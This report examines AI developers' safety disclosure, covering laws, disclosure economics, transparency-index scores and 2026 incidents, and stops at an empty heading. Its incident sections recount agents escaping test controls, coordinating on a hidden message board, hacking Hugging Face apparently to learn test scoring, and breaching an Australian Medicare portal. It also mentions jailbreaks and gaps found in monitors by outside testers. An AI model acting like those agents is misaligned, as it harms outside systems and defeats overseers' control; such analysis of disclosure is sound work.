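# Transparency and data sharing by AI developers: what should be mandatory or automatic, and what left to discretion

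## What safety information do AI developers hold, and who could receive it?

For safety regulators, AI transparency means the sharing of information about an AI system by the company that built it. The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, use new models internally before selling them, and hold the logs when something goes wrong. Governments, independent researchers, competitors and customers learn of many dangers only if a developer tells them. Information is safety-relevant if it would change an informed outsider's estimate of the danger posed by a model or by how a developer works.

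Developers first shared this information voluntarily. The California Legislature found in *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. California and the European Union now require some disclosures. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that US federal law imposes no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

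Much of what the public sees comes from two kinds of document that developers publish. A system card accompanies a model and gives its test results and safeguards. A safety framework explains how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models in general. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one example, and OpenAI (2026) published another in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Developers have varied in what they publish and when. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

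### The kinds of information

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic published detailed test results for its model Mythos before releasing it, including results that showed a significant leap in cyber capabilities.

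Incidents are events in which a model did harm or escaped its developer's control. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models bypassed the controls that should have cut them off from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should also report near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. In a recent near miss, an Anthropic test model submitted 19 US visa applications through a public web form in August 2026, and the State Department processed none of them, according to an official cited in UA.News' *US requires AI companies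 to report incidents*.

Models that are good at hacking also find software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder in. The OpenAI models in the July attack exploited several in shared infrastructure. The software's maintainers need the details quickly, and before other people get them, because attackers could use them until the flaws are fixed.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Earlier writers counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. They do so because a publicly available model may also be writing the code that trains its successor, and the narrower definition would miss it. Relevant facts include how long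 models run without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Anthropic gave some figures of this kind, which only it is in a position to collect, in September 2026. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time. It also reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of research and development, meaning it took a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mainly reviewed and approved.

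A developer also knows how well its safeguards work, both the filters that block dangerous requests and the monitors that track what models do inside the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers with access to unpublished versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

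Developers also see signs of misuse by outsiders, because customers' requests pass through their systems. Gizmodo describes an OpenAI report on scams, cyberattacks and government-linked influence campaigns that the company had disrupted. Each developer sees only the part of a campaign that runs on its own models.

Safety methods are a different kind of information, because a rival could adopt them to make its own models safer. OpenAI has published a method in which AI models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's written rules for model behaviour.

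Training data shapes a model's knowledge and behavior. An older Californian law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about the data they used. This information matters for safety as well as for copyright and privacy, because a compromised or misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could poison later models if it generates their training data.

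### The recipients

Publication reaches everybody at once, including journalists, academics and customers, and also criminals and foreign intelligence services. A developer cannot take it back.

A regulator can receive information that should not be made public, and can act on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that European incident reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient must be able to keep the information secure, understand it, respond to it, and do so impartially. At least the first three depend partly on funding. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the main American agency for AI testing has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British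 counterpart.

Independent evaluators and auditors examine a developer's evidence but cannot punish the developer. Anthropic plans to give outside reviewers a nearly complete version of its risk reports and to let them publish their disagreements, but not the confidential details. It concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work and calls the practice an experiment.

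Rival developers can use news of a failure to check their own models, but they are also the ones from whom a company most wants to protect its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Kolt and colleagues propose that a developer receive reports only if it contributes them. Rivals would get information on risks, harms and countermeasures, while only governments would get the commercially sensitive details of how companies develop and deploy models. They admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a product feature.

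The people and firms affected by an incident need information most urgently, but they often have the least contact with the developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

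### Three separate choices

Arguments about "mandatory transparency" often confuse three separate choices. The first is whether sharing is compulsory, meaning that a law or binding rule requires it and penalizes failure to comply, or voluntary. The second is whether sharing is automatic, meaning that a date, event or measurement specified in advance triggers it, or left to the developer to decide case by case. The third is whether information is shared publicly or only with chosen recipients, such as a regulator or an evaluator.

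A disclosure can be automatic without being compulsory, though people easily confuse the two. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its current models, every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything new. No statute sets that timetable, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy, which it revised four times between February and July 2026. While the promise stands, though, a new report is due once enough time has passed.

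California's SB 53 legally requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it leaves them to judge whether some incidents qualify. For example, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it only if the deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. No number defines "materially". The developer holds the evidence and judges first, so if it considers the risk unchanged, it files no report and the state may never learn that the question arose.

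Some schemes combine discretion with target deadlines. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company will disclose behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety staff then decide whether to investigate, and the review includes a judgement on whether disclosure is appropriate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The timetable for publication starts only after these decisions. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News's *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

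| Disclosure | Compulsory or voluntary | What sets it off | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summary with each new frontier model | Compulsory | The release | Public | California Legislature |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Compulsory | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State emergency office | California Legislature |
| Cybersecurity incident at a company listed on a US stock exchange | Compulsory | The company's judgement that investors would find it material | Public | CNA |
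| Model deceiving its developer | Compulsory | A judgement that risk has materially increased | State emergency office | California Legislature |
| Risk Report | Voluntary | Three to six months | Public | Anthropic |
| Misalignment report | Voluntary | Staff judgement, then a target date in simpler cases | Public | Gulf News |
| Warning to an organisation that a model has breached | Voluntary, unless another law applies | OpenAI's confidence that an incident occurred | The organisation | The Straits Times |

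The remaining combination is a voluntary, automatic flow of information to a selected recipient. Scripps News reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems comparable to what its own risk teams have. This would come close if the access were continuous and did not require approval each time.

### Two opposing principles

One argument for developers sharing safety information widely is that outsiders bear the risk. If a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, most of the victims will have had no say in its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to a clear standard and independent parties check it. Early warning also helps biosecurity experts and officials, who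 can prepare for a new capability only if they know about it. For this reason, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants companies to disclose a dangerous capability soon after they notice it, without waiting for the product launch.

Outsiders can also find mistakes. OpenAI's own tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and Transformer suggests that external experts might have spotted the problem. Wildeford objects that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Supporters of disclosure add that it is a light form of regulation, since developers can still choose their own safety measures and only have to let others see them.

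Under the other principle, sharing should be selective because some information helps attackers or rivals. A precise description of a monitoring system would help a criminal or a misaligned model evade it. Disclosing the share of computing power that a company devotes to internal work could reveal a training run long before the product appears. Charnock and colleagues also warn that news of one company moving much of its computing power to automated research could push competitors to speed up their own, increasing the risk that the disclosure was meant to reduce. California's lawmakers accepted part of this reasoning when they exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, on the ground that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

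A second argument for selective sharing is that some reports take more work to produce than their information justifies. Testing a model well takes skilled staff, computing power and time, and a deadline can make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its self-imposed three-month limit. According to the company's history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the delay produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do). This is one company's account of its own missed deadline, and it supports a longer interval more than it supports having none.

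Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted third parties. Few advocates of selective sharing would object to that in principle. The evidence on outside scrutiny fits this arrangement fairly well. Rein and the government testers found flaws in safeguards because companies gave them access, without anyone first having to publish a description of the safeguards.

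But a summary can contain too little detail to check. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer studied OpenAI's published results for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The analyst also doubted that OpenAI could tell. Under the compromise, members of the public who cannot judge from the summary have to rely on a regulator or evaluator having asked for the rest, understood it and been free to object.

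## Why would a developer keep safety information to itself?

A well-known result in economics suggests that developers will disclose safety information without a government mandate. If customers, investors and officials think worse of a company that says nothing, a company with good results will publish them, and companies with the next-best results will have to follow. Economists call this "unraveling". Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* (1981), reached the result independently.

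Milgrom described a salesman who knows several facts about a product and a buyer who does not know its quality. The salesman's commission grows with his sales. He may conceal any fact or be vague about it, but he cannot lie. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, she adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that he withholds a fact only when it is very bad. The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

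### How unraveling works, and where it stops

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own. Outsiders estimate a silent developer's score at 50, the average, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing its score. Only developers between 0 and 50 are then still silent, so outsiders lower their estimate to 25, and every developer above 25 publishes. The estimate keeps halving, and after ten rounds it is below 0.1. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

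On this reasoning, a government only needs to punish lies. Milgrom gave truth-in-advertising laws and product demonstrations as reasons a salesman might be unable to misreport. Even the case against mandates therefore relies on a law or some way for outsiders to check claims.

It also assumes that a developer loses nothing by publishing. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper *Discretionary Disclosure* added a "proprietary cost", the loss a firm suffers when it reveals something that others can use against it. For an AI developer this could include lost trade secrets and lawsuits, and writing a report also takes staff time. Suppose publishing takes 20 points off a developer's value. Outsiders again start by valuing silent developers at 50, but now only developers above 70 publish, because one with a score of 65 would be left with 45. The silent average drops to 35, so developers above 55 publish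 too. The cut-off then falls to 47.5, to 43.75 and so on, but never below 40. A developer with a score of 40 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 20, which is also the average of the silent developers between 0 and 40. The two in five developers who score below 40 therefore stay silent.

If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, the cut-off for publishing is twice the cost of publishing, so at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. The worst developers gain most from this, because outsiders give every silent developer the same value. At a cost of 20, for example, they value a developer with a score of 5 and one with a score of 35 at 20 each. A regulator would judge the silent group correctly on average but could not tell which of its members were dangerous.

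Ronald Dye showed in his 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that unraveling can fail even when publication costs nothing. If some firms lack the information, a firm that has it can pass for one of them. Suppose half of all developers have tested their models, half have not, and outsiders cannot tell which is which. Silence is then weaker evidence of a bad result, because the untested developers average 50. Tested developers publish only if they score above about 41, and the rest stay silent like the untested. Something like this happened when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety results. For weeks, according to Transformer, outsiders did not know whether Google had run any safety tests. A rule requiring developers only to state whether they had tested would stop them from passing as untested and could restart unraveling.

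Whether readers can check a claim matters as much as the cost of disclosing it. If a developer can claim any score it likes, readers have no reason to believe a claim of 90, and an honest developer gains nothing by making it. Readers must also understand what they are told. The analyst who could not interpret OpenAI's results for o1-preview had no basis for judging the company more or less favorably.

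A company may also withhold information because it doesn't know what its audience wants, a case that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) raises. For example, a security firm would welcome a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities because it could use that skill, while an official might worry about attacks. When audiences disagree about which result is best, no company clearly has the best result to report, so none has an obvious reason to disclose first.

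Finally, a developer has less reason to disclose safety information if nobody can penalize it for staying silent. Shareholders in a listed company can do so by selling their shares. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies. A 2012 US law, the JOBS Act, lets private companies raise vast sums without public filings. Private investors may ask for safety information before they invest, and a company may give it to them, but the public does not see it. Strauss and O'Reilly criticize listed companies' AI disclosures too, calling them "platitudes". They want the US securities regulator to say in plain English which AI incidents a company must report.

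### Benefits that go to other people

Unraveling leads developers to publish only the information they gain from publishing, but some reports mainly help others. Suppose a developer discovers that a common method of monitoring models misses a certain kind of attack. Writing this up would cost it 10 in staff time and lost advantage, and would save each of its four rivals 4. The report is worth writing because the total savings of 16 exceed the cost of 10. But the developer would bear the whole cost and receive none of the savings, so it does not write the report, even if it has nothing to hide.

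Developers could fix part of the problem by agreement. If all five wrote one such report each, each would spend 10 and save 16. A developer that read the other four reports but wrote none would still save 16 and spend nothing, and the agreement would collapse if enough members did this. Kolt and colleagues propose that only contributors receive reports, a rule that would deter such free-riding without a statute.

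A club in which developers trade safety reports is a real but limited alternative to a mandate. Members would write the reports that are useful to one another, but the club gives them no reason to warn hospitals, power companies and other possible victims, which have no reports to trade.

### The penalty on candour

A developer that volunteers bad news can end up worse off than one that keeps quiet. If two developers each have ten incidents in a year, and one publishes all ten while the other publishes two, a reader with Milgrom's extreme skepticism would suspect the second. But a journalist, a legislator or a plaintiff's lawyer has more material on the first, and will probably ask it more questions. Milgrom's theory holds only if the audience punishes silence more than bad news, and developers have reason to doubt that theirs does.

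The law can make this penalty larger. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company takes on much less legal risk by promising "appropriate" measures than by promising to stop development when a model reaches a stated test score, but the vaguer promise gives readers less information.

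A candid developer might welcome a mandate, because if every company had to report the same events, readers would be less likely to mistake the company that reports most for the most dangerous one. The mandate would have to define precisely what counts as an incident, though. If companies decided that for themselves, the candid ones would still report more than the others and attract more of the attention.

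### What developers publish when nobody makes them

The broadest test of voluntary practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team of academics, mostly from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has run since 2023. (A foundation model is any large model that others build on, so the term is broader than "frontier model".) The first edition scored ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

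The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information that it makes public in enough detail. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then correct the record or publish more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

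| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |

The editions in the table are not comparable enough to show that transparency improved and then collapsed. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several others stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret because in 2024 the team asked companies to submit their own reports for the first time, and companies used them to publish new information on 16.6 items on average.

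Participation rates are clearer evidence. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. As in the problem Dye described, an outsider cannot easily tell whether such explanations are true or a cover for a poor score.

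The legal and commercial risks of disclosure explain much of the pattern. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data and that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power revealed the least about it. IBM, which scored 95, put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, and a company building models at that scale probably has fewer secrets that a frontier rival would want.

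It also matters who the customers are. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about them and often has the staff to understand the answer. These are roughly the conditions under which unraveling should work. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers is evidently not enough.

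Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results may lead to lawsuits. Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat its risk tests, so readers mostly had to take the other companies' word for their results.

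### Grades for safety frameworks

The index's overall score is a poor guide to safety disclosure, because revealing how much water a company used in training counts as much as publishing risk tests. Anthropic scored 46 overall and OpenAI 35, but both did considerably better on the items about risks and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety, grading twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one where its treatment is exemplary. One of the study's four main categories, risk governance, covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and how much the company tells outsiders.

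| Developer | Index: risks | Index: safeguards | Framework: overall | Framework: risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% | 21% | 15% |
| Google | 20% | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Amazon | 40% | 60% | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |

The median framework scored 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each point would score 54%, so the companies could promise far more than they do, at least on paper.

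These grades should be read with care because they compare frameworks with an ideal from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues expected low scores. The grades also measure only written promises, so a company with strict internal rules will score badly if its public document is terse, and a company that ignores its own framework will still score well if the document is well written. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third overall and second on governance. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they graded, which dates from May 2025.

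The grades are still useful on one point, because they penalise vagueness. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Milgrom's salesman could also be vague, but his buyer treated a vague answer as a bad one. Readers of safety frameworks seem more forgiving, or at least have not penalised vagueness enough to stop it.

xAI went further than vagueness. Its draft framework named specific capability levels that would count as dangerous. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those levels in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, which followed in August, no longer contained them. xAI had also said that it would share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a system card. Nothing in the study establishes why the company removed the levels, and it may have had a technical reason. But no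 rule obliged it to give one.

### Have developers already shared enough?

Developers can fairly reply that they have published a lot voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and all twelve companies in the study signed a pledge to publish one, which was launched at a summit in Seoul in 2024. No law required it at the time. Every company that the transparency index scored in both 2023 and 2024 released something new in 2024. Eight of the thirteen companies in the latest edition describe how they protect their models from theft, and some did so for the first time because the index team asked. In an earlier count, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House such protections had published nothing about them.

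This record is good evidence that companies can make many disclosures without much harm to themselves. Anthropic and Google both published enough about theft prevention to earn the point, although companies often say that openness about security would help attackers, and these two give security as their reason for withholding other items. Scores also range from 14 to 95, which would be surprising if competition made openness impossible. This suggests that companies have more choice than they sometimes claim, although the highest scorers are not the companies competing most closely.

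The record cannot show that the information still missing is harmless, because outsiders can count the reports developers published but not the ones they decided against writing. In 2026, some developers took weeks to disclose serious incidents. The companies were also under pressure, since they had made pledges to governments, academics were ranking them, and legislators were drafting laws. Even so, six companies that signed the Seoul pledge, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study.

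Developers can also easily stop disclosing information voluntarily. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but omitted all three in 2025, although its overall score was the third highest.

The large developers' scores seem inconsistent with unraveling, which predicts that the best of them would publish more to set themselves apart and that the others would then have to do the same. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body for AI safety called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little reward for a high one.

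## What happened in 2026 when disclosure of incidents was left to the developers?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged incidents that they had not made public when they happened. US law gave them little guidance on whether they had to disclose them. Incidents are a harder test of voluntary disclosure than system cards and safety frameworks, because the news is bad and the developer may be the only one that has it.

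Four dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the people affected were told, and when the public was told. If the developer discovered the incident long after it happened, its monitoring probably failed. A long delay between discovery and notice means that someone at the company chose to wait or that no one made a decision.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Event to publication |
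|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 3 days, 8 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | 98 days |
| OpenAI: US government websites | – | – | – | Late September | – |
| OpenAI: New South Wales government | About the start of October | – | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | About a week |
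| Anthropic: three companies | From April | – | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Meta: outside computer systems | – | – | – | 5 August | – |
| Google | May | – | – | September, after a press report | 3 to 5 months |

A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below. The Hugging Face delays are measured from the end of the attack. Only two incidents have all four dates. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about a breach it had already recorded.

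### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly three days after the attack ended. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software into an account.

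Hugging Face did not know whose model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Both guesses implied a hostile outsider rather than a developer's own test going wrong. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent was responsible.

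OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an alert on 19 July revealed unusual activity on its own systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because it had caught the attacker taking them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI published a statement the following day.

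OpenAI was quick after 20 July, but some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating with one another.

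The date of discovery therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI published one day after its security team linked its agents to Hugging Face, and eight weeks after an internal team first saw agents breaking out of their limits. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The events before 11 July were near misses, which Kolt and colleagues want developers to report. Nobody outside OpenAI could have asked why the testing had resumed.

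### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach took far longer to come out. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

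The e-mail went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody noticed it until a daily check of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the e-mail, so the government caused part of the delay. The e-mail was reasonably clear. It said that an OpenAI model had read internal files, reported no sign that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing.

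The public heard about the incident from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's agent read information including aggregate health statistics, file names and parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. The portal's operator was unaware of a flaw in it for twelve weeks, and OpenAI knew about the flaw for the last four of them.

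On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying that the company's response "was not good enough". Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This plausibly explains the choice of mailbox, but not the four-week delay.

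### Did one report lead to others?

The clearest effect of the Hugging Face affair was that OpenAI began a wide review of its models' past behaviour, which uncovered the Medicare breach. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the review also found that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, which OpenAI disclosed in late September. The review now goes back to November 2025.

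There is some evidence that a developer's report of an incident led a competitor to search its own records too. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the result.

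Nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta followed six days later. Its models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's news may have prompted both companies to look for similar incidents, or they may have already known and preferred to publish while a rival was getting most of the attention. The dates alone are not enough to tell which. Google, by contrast, confirmed the events of May only after journalists had reported them.

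Hugging Face's first post also had a more practical result. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models. Other companies could also learn from the post to have a usable model ready in advance.

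### The incidents missing from the table

Every developer's disclosure in the table came after 16 July, by which time a victim had already gone public. The earliest events at Anthropic and Google were then two to three months old and still unpublished, though it is unclear when either company discovered them. The year therefore offers little evidence of what developers do when nobody outside has noticed an incident. The best example in the developers' favour is the Medicare breach, which the government learned about from OpenAI.

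The measured delays are also biased downwards, because a delay can be measured only once the incident becomes public. Suppose a developer publishes half its incidents after ten days and the other half after a year. Six months after the incidents, an outsider would see only the quickly published half and conclude that the developer always takes ten days.

The rows are also weak evidence of which company is the most dangerous. OpenAI accounts for four of the seven, but it has also searched billions of runs, and a company that never searched would have no incidents on record. Outsiders find some incidents on their own, but only those that left traces outside the company. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Reuters, 2026) mentions researchers who have identified further incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents.

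Developers also have a reason to keep down the number of incidents they report. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the week it published its technical report, and California's sent one about a week after the disclosure about American government sites. It is fair to investigate a serious breach, but as Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face attack quiet for long, since the victim was already investigating, but a developer whose victim has noticed nothing can choose whether to disclose.

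### What the first statements left out

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and promised more. It updated the statement several times, and some of the additions considerably changed the account of what had happened.

| Question | OpenAI on 21 July | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was the unreleased model? | A "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 July: a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
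| Did the agents use other organisations' services without permission? | Not mentioned | 28 July: they had entered four accounts on four other services |
| Had there been warnings? | Not mentioned | August: yes, in May, June and early July |
| Did the agents cooperate? | Not mentioned | 5 August: yes, through a message board |
| Why did they attack? | To obtain the answers to a test | 26 August: mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR |
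| What exactly had OpenAI told them to do? | A general description | Missing from OpenAI's report of 26 August |

In July, Arnold and Llerena listed many of the questions that the first statement had left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. The answers determine how worried people should be, because an attack without earlier warning signs would suggest that models have become harder to predict, whereas an attack after three missed warnings would suggest that the company was not paying enough attention.

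Security concerns do not explain these gaps, because a criminal would gain nothing from learning that OpenAI had received an alert in June, or that the prototype was never going on sale. The people who wrote the July statement may not have known what the responders saw in June, which could explain some of the gaps. The statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement left out the exchange with Hugging Face that had revealed what the activity was.

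OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August and published its 37-page report three weeks later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report still omitted the specific prompt given to the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem of 29 July, which was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from the company's systems.

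### What METR added

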